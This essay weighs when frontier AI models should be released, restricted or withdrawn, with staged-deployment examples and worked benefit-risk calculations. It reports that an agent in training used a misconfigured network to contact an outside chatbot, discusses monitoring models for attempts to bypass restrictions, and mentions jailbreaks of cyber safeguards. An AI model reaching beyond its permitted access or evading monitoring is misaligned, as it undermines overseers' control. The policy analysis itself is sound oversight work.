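In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. It trains frontier models without internet access. In the second stage, employees use the model for real work, and the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It first tests whether the model tries to bypass restrictions, and monitors everything the model does.

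The third stage is release to outsiders. OpenAI adds safety tests, publishes the results, and has outside organisations test its most capable models. After release, it also investigates suspicious accounts, which can reveal misuse that a filter missed by checking one request at a time. The vetted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences belong to this stage.

The middle stage works like a pilot with trusted users, so it will miss much of what criminals would try. It also exposes OpenAI's own systems to the model, and a failure there could spread to customers.

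### What the developers said they were giving up

A benefit-risk assessment requires knowing the benefit forgone and how much risk the developer would have accepted. None of the four decisions included a figure for either.

| Decision | Benefit forgone | Risk that would have been acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected defenders | "Myriad other benefits", with no estimate of their size | None stated, but a wider release needed safeguards against the most dangerous outputs |
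| Suspension of Fable 5 | Anthropic pointed to hundreds of millions of users; the government's letter gave no details | Anthropic defended a risk "comparable" to that of existing models; the government named no level |
| Astra without its strongest cyber functions | Some legitimate work wrongly flagged, with no estimate of how much | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | None in the stated reason | None, only that the model fell short of what OpenAI wanted |

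OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the phrase "sufficiently minimized," which leaves unclear whether one successful attack a year would be too many. Anthropic's standard for Fable 5 is more informative because it refers to marginal risk, but its baseline changes with the models on the market.

The companies disclosed more about their own losses. OpenAI said in August that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company also acknowledged a competitive disadvantage from pausing training in September. These losses do not include those of a doctor or programmer who had to wait.

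OpenAI may be able to do better, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* says it already estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It could publish a rough range for a model like Astra, with and without the restricted functions, so that readers could see how much risk the restriction removed.

### What a withdrawal rule needs

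The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes developers setting risk thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause a deployment. A usable rule names a signal to watch, the level that triggers action, a deadline, and someone with the authority to act, whereas a promise to pause if something goes wrong is too vague.

Suppose the signal is a report that someone has bypassed a model's cybersecurity safeguards. The level that triggers action might be a method that unlocks at least half of the forbidden functions in a standard test. Once testers confirm such a method, the safety officer on duty has two hours to switch those functions off, and only a committee of the board can restore them. The officer doesn't have to ask the chief executive first, because waiting for an answer could take too long. Restoring the functions is left to the committee because an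 officer who could do it alone would face pressure to do it quickly.

Under that rule, the narrow jailbreak that Anthropic described would not have led to a suspension. The government had the authority to act against Fable 5 and set an immediate deadline, but nobody outside the government knew what signal, or what level of it, would trigger a suspension. The government also did not announce in advance what would end the suspension. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal by saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a legal process with clear and fair rules.

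OpenAI's rule of August 2026 has all four parts, though it covers training and testing inside the company, not released models. The signal is an alert that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to continue.

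OpenAI had a real breach a month later, on 20 September, when an agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but OpenAI stopped the work only two and a half hours later. If the August rule covers this kind of alert, the teams missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

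OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A faster switch would have saved little time on 20 September, because most of the delay came between the first human check and the decision to stop. The more important change is that the system now stops the work automatically when it detects that a model in training has reached the internet. An automatic stop makes sense during training because a false alarm only interrupts some research, whereas a false alarm on a public model could cut off a hospital that uses it.

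The right threshold for suspending a public model depends on what users lose during the suspension. In the earlier consumer example, a month without the new model cost users $290 million, or about $10 million a day. Suppose there is an alarm about criminals using the model and, if it is real, another day of access would let them do $500 million of damage. A one-day suspension is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a one-in-50 chance of being real.

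If users had no other AI tools, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate implies that a one-day suspension would cost them about $470 million, and the developer would need to be 94% sure before suspending the model. A developer that keeps an older, safer model running can therefore act on much weaker evidence. At a one-in-50 threshold, most suspensions will turn out to be unnecessary, so they need to be short, and customers should know beforehand that they may happen.

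### Who gets vetted access

Restricted access can be criticised for favouring large companies and America's allies. Of the 11 launch partners for Mythos Preview, ten were large American companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and the other was the Linux Foundation. Anthropic openly linked the project to keeping the United States and its allies ahead in AI. When the government relaxed its controls in June, Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organisations, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*.

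Money can also affect who gets access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. A company in that position has a reason to favour big customers over a charity that maintains a small but widely used program.

The best reply is that a few large organisations maintain much of the software that everyone uses, and everyone who installs a repair benefits from it. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and lets maintainers of free software apply for access. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the trusted partners, called giving them extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

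That reply does not cover software that no partner uses. A hospital in Nairobi may depend on a records system from a small local firm, and if the firm has no access to the model, attackers who later obtain a similar one may be the first to examine the system's code. The reply is also weaker for other benefits. If a vetted model helps one bank write software faster, its competitors gain nothing.

Published criteria would remove some of the unfairness. An organisation based anywhere could qualify by showing what it protects and how it would keep the model secure, and it could appeal if the developer refused. The application process that Anthropic opened in October is closer to this than the invitations it sent in April. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, so that companies selling access would no longer decide who gets it.

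### How soon rivals catch up

Others object that restricting a model achieves little because a rival will soon release a similar one. Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long. Ball considered the model about as capable as expected for its size and computing power, which suggests that any developer with similar resources could match it. He wants frontier AI to spread quickly through the economy.

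The dates from 2026 suggest a lead of a few months. OpenAI first said that Astra might have reached the Critical level four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and confirmed it just under a month later. The two companies described similar abilities but did not measure them on the same test, and one pair of models is weak evidence about how long later leads will last. Cheaper versions can follow even sooner. GPT-6.1 Sol came out within a month of the announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level. It is nearly as good as Astra at professional work, but it may not be as close at hacking.

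Restricting a new model to defenders for even a few months can reduce the harm from its release. Suppose defenders use the model to find 1,000 serious software flaws and can repair 200 a month. If attackers get a similar tool five months later, defenders will have repaired all the flaws. With a two-month lead, they repair 400 and leave 600 open, which is still better than releasing the model to both sides on the same day. The restriction has little value if defenders don't use the time or users don't install the repairs.

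A competitor can also catch up without making the dangerous functions available to everyone. When OpenAI caught up, it too restricted the strongest functions. It had said in August that such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. The lead that matters lasts until someone releases those functions without effective safeguards or publishes the weights of a model that has them. It could last long after a competitor builds a similar model, but a single careless developer could end it.

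OpenAI has proposed that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before they pass agreed levels of capability, so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. Until such an agreement exists, a developer can set a date to review each restriction. If a rival has released the same functions by then, the restriction protects few people and the developer can lift it. Otherwise, defenders may still need the time the restriction gives them.

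## A release decision worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a new model to everyone. The model would give 100 million users $80 more benefit each per year than the models they already have, or $8 billion in total. It would also add a yearly probability *p* of an attack that kills 10,000 people. At $13 million per death, the attack would do $130 billion of harm. These numbers are all assumptions and don't describe a real model.

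### The break-even point

General release is worth $8 billion − *p* × $130 billion a year, which is positive as long as *p* is below 8/130, or about 6.2%. At that probability, the release would kill 615 people a year on average, and the harm would cancel the users' gain.

The $13 million figure is slightly out of date. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, recommends $14.1 million for American health regulations, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, now gives $14.2 million. Using $14.1 million lowers the break-even point to 5.7%. Across Kearsley's range, the break-even point falls from 12.1% to 3.7%.

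The $80 is harder to check, because nobody has measured what a single release adds. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the average user's $124.50 a month comes to about $1,500 a year for all AI tools, so $80 would mean that one release makes AI about 5% more valuable. The average was $98 a month in July 2025 and rose over the next eight months by $26.50 a month, or about $320 a year. The $80 would be a quarter of that rise, to which every company's releases contributed, as did whatever users learned in the meantime. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average fell slightly between March and July 2026, so $80 is probably generous. At $30, which the earlier consumer example implies, the break-even point would be 2.3%.

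### Why industrial safety limits are so much stricter

Applied to this model, the British and Dutch limits on societal risk are far below the break-even point.

| Rule | Highest *p* for 10,000 deaths | Expected deaths per year at that *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit equals harm | 6.2% | 615 |
| British criterion, extended in proportion | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| Dutch rule | 1 in 100 billion | 0.0000001 |

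The British criterion limits the chance of an event that kills 50 people to one in 5,000 a year. An attack that kills 10,000 people is 200 times as deadly, so the limit becomes 200 times lower, or one in a million a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive extended the criterion in the same way in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it wrote for inspectors of major industrial sites and has since withdrawn.

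Extended like this, the criterion allows 0.01 expected deaths a year, a harm valued at $130,000, regardless of the size of the benefit. The model's benefit is more than 60,000 times that harm, but a model that gave its users $8 million of benefit would face the same limit as one that gave them $8 billion.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* bases the criterion on the risk from one site, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged that risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies the criterion directly only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not suit even the risk of a dam bursting. The people near the Canvey Island installations were also not asked to weigh a product that 100 million people would use.

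The Dutch rule is stricter still. For an accident that kills 50 people, it is 500 times stricter than the British criterion. The frequency it allows falls with the square of the number of deaths, so at 10,000 deaths the gap grows by another factor of 200, to 100,000.

The Dutch limit also depends on how many dangerous sites there are. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a university textbook, shows how to divide a national limit among *n* sites. Each site's limit for an accident that kills *N* people is *C*/*N*², where

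*C* = (100*β* / (3√*n*))²

The factor *β* is higher when people choose the risk and benefit from it. It is 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory that brings the resident no benefit. The 3 represents aversion to large accidents. With 1,000 sites and *β* at 0.03, *C* is 0.001, which gives the Dutch rule.

If the AI model were the only source of such risk, its limit would be 1,000 times higher, at one in 100 million. If a regulator also treated the risk like driving, the limit would rise to about one in 90,000. The same formula can give limits that differ by a factor of a million, depending on how many sources of risk share the national total and whether the people at risk have a choice. For strangers who never use AI, the factory value seems a better fit than the driving value.

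The break-even calculation would count the 615 deaths the same way whether the victims were users who had accepted the risk or people who had never heard of the model. The industrial limits protect people who did not agree to the risk, but they can also block a product that would prevent more deaths than it caused. Both regulators allow some judgement. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines, and Dutch authorities may accept a site above the line if they justify doing so.

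### Adding a restricted release

The developer could instead give the model only to vetted users. Suppose this keeps a tenth of the benefit, or $800 million a year, and a hundredth of the added risk. The restricted release is worth $0.8 billion − *p* × $1.3 billion, and it beats general release when

*p* > 7.2 / 128.7

which is about 5.6%.

| *p* | General release, $ billion a year | Restricted release, $ billion a year |
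|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.70 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 7% | −1.10 | 0.71 |

At 5.8%, general release still does more good than harm, but the restricted release does better. A developer that only asked whether the benefits of general release exceed its harms would make the wrong choice.

The switching point depends much more on how much benefit the restriction keeps than on exactly how much risk remains. If the restriction removed all the added risk, the switch would come at 5.5% instead of 5.6%. If it kept half the benefit, the switch would come at 3.1%. A restriction that kept a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the risk would be useless, because its value would always be a tenth of general release's and would turn negative at the same point.

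The hundredth is a guess. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also estimates the harm from each form of release by multiplying the harm under public access by a single number, which is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 for downloadable weights. The paper calls its numbers illustrative and says the evidence is weakest on how much each form of release changes the risk.

A regulator that followed the ALARP principle would restrict the model at a much lower *p*. At a *p* of 1%, restriction gives up $7.2 billion of benefit to prevent about $1.3 billion of harm, a ratio of 5.6. HSE mentions a suggested upper limit of ten for this ratio, which would require the developer to restrict the model whenever *p* was above 0.56%.

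### When the attack would kill ten million people

If the attack killed ten million people, the loss would be $130 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Because the harm is 1,000 times as large, the break-even point for general release falls to about 0.0062%. The restricted release becomes better than general release above 0.0056%, or one in 18,000. Above about 0.062%, even the restricted release does more harm than good, so the developer should not release the model. The British criterion would fall to one in a billion and the Dutch rule to one in 100 quadrillion.

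Restriction is better if *p* is one in 10,000, and general release is better if it is one in 100,000, but nobody can estimate the probability of such an attack that precisely. The developer still has good reason to start with the restricted release, because wrongly releasing the model to everyone could cost far more than wrongly restricting it. Restricting a safe model costs at most $7.2 billion a year. If *p* is one in 1,000, general release costs an expected $122 billion a year, compared with $0.5 billion for the restricted release.

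### Changing one assumption at a time

The table below uses the earlier example of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, with *p* set deliberately high, at 1%, so that the harm is large enough to matter in the comparison. General release would then add 100 expected deaths a year and still come out $6.7 billion ahead. Each row changes one part of the case.

| What changes | General release, $ billion | Restricted release, $ billion | Best choice | Does the decision change? |
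|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7 | 0.8 | General | – |
| The attack kills ten million people | −1,292 | −12.2 | No release | Yes |
| The benefit goes to patients with a fatal disease | 6.7 | 7.2 | Restricted | Yes |
| The danger is permanent, and a year of tests would reveal it | 3.0 over two years | 7.9 over two years, with general release in the second year if the model is safe | Restricted during the tests | Yes |
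| A rival releases a similar model after four months | 2.2 | 0.3 | General | No |
| *p* could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% | 3.2 on average | 0.8 on average | General, or tests first | Only if tests can narrow the range |

Suppose the $8 billion benefit goes to patients with a fatal disease instead of being spread over 100 million users. Kearsley values a year of life at $611,000, so the benefit amounts to about 13,000 extra years of life. Someone who thinks small conveniences can never outweigh a death could now accept the comparison, because both sides involve lives. The total benefit is the same, so the break-even point for general release does not change. But restricted release becomes more attractive, because the developer can deliver most of the benefit through hospitals and researchers. If restricted access keeps 90% of the benefit, it becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds 0.62%.

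The decision would stay the same even if general release were the only way to reach the patients. This might be the case if they lived far from any hospital and used the model themselves.

**Permanent danger.** Suppose the model's extra benefit lasts two years, but attackers who learn from it keep that knowledge, so the added danger lasts ten years even if the model is withdrawn. General release then brings $16 billion of benefit and $13 billion of expected harm. The benefit still exceeds the harm by $3 billion, so permanence alone does not change the decision.

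Now suppose the 1% reflects a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, with a 10% yearly probability of an attack, and a 90% chance that it adds no risk. A year of tests would show which is true. If the developer waits for the results and releases the model only if it is safe, the expected benefit is 90% of $8 billion, or $7.2 billion. This is more than twice the value of releasing at once, and the difference is the option value of waiting. A restricted release during the tests adds another $0.7 billion. If the developer learned nothing from the tests, general release at once would again be best.

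If a rival releases a model in four months that gives users the same service and attackers the same help, the developer's release adds benefit and risk for only a third of the year. Each falls to a third of its full-year value, so the break-even point stays at 6.2%. The developer has less to gain from releasing, but general release is still the best choice.

The result would be less favourable if the rival served ordinary users equally well but kept attackers out. The first developer's release would then add benefit for only four months but add risk all year, and the break-even point would fall to 2.1%. General release would still be worth about $1.4 billion at a *p* of 1%, but a rival with good safeguards is a reason for more caution.

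**An uncertain probability.** Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value is 1%, but the 10% value raises the average to 3.7%. General release still has the best average result, though there is a one-in-three chance that *p* is 10%, in which case release loses $5 billion a year on average.

Tests that established the value of *p* would let the developer restrict the model if *p* was 10% and release it otherwise. Over a year of use, that would raise the expected value from $3.2 billion to $5.1 billion. A month's delay would cost about $270 million, so a month of tests would be well worth it if they could establish *p*. If they were unlikely to, the developer could reasonably release the model without them. Someone who worried more about the worst case than the average would choose the restricted release, which has a positive expected value at all three values of *p*.

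### Mistakes the case exposes

The largest mistake would be to count the total benefit of AI instead of the benefit the release adds. At about $1,500 per user, 100 million users get $149 billion a year from all their AI tools. If the developer credited all of that to the release, the break-even probability would be 115%, so the release would be justified even if the model were certain to kill 10,000 people every year.

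A developer can also measure benefit and harm over different periods. In the example with the rival, suppose the developer counted a full year of benefit but argued that its model added risk for only four months. The break-even point would rise from 6.2% to 18%, although the model had not changed.

Using the middle of a range as if it were the average hides most of the risk. When *p* was uncertain, this would have given 100 expected deaths a year instead of 370. The error grows as the range widens, so it is largest for the attacks that researchers understand least.

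Borrowing a limit from another industry without its conditions can be just as misleading. A developer and a critic could both apply the Dutch formula correctly and get limits of one in 90,000 and one in 100 billion, respectively, because they made different assumptions about how many sources share the risk and how much choice people have in taking it.

Finally, a developer might treat the break-even point as the amount of risk it is entitled to impose. At a *p* of 6%, general release still yields a net gain of $200 million a year over no release, or $2 per user. Each user would gain $80 before counting the deaths, and the release would kill 600 people a year on average.
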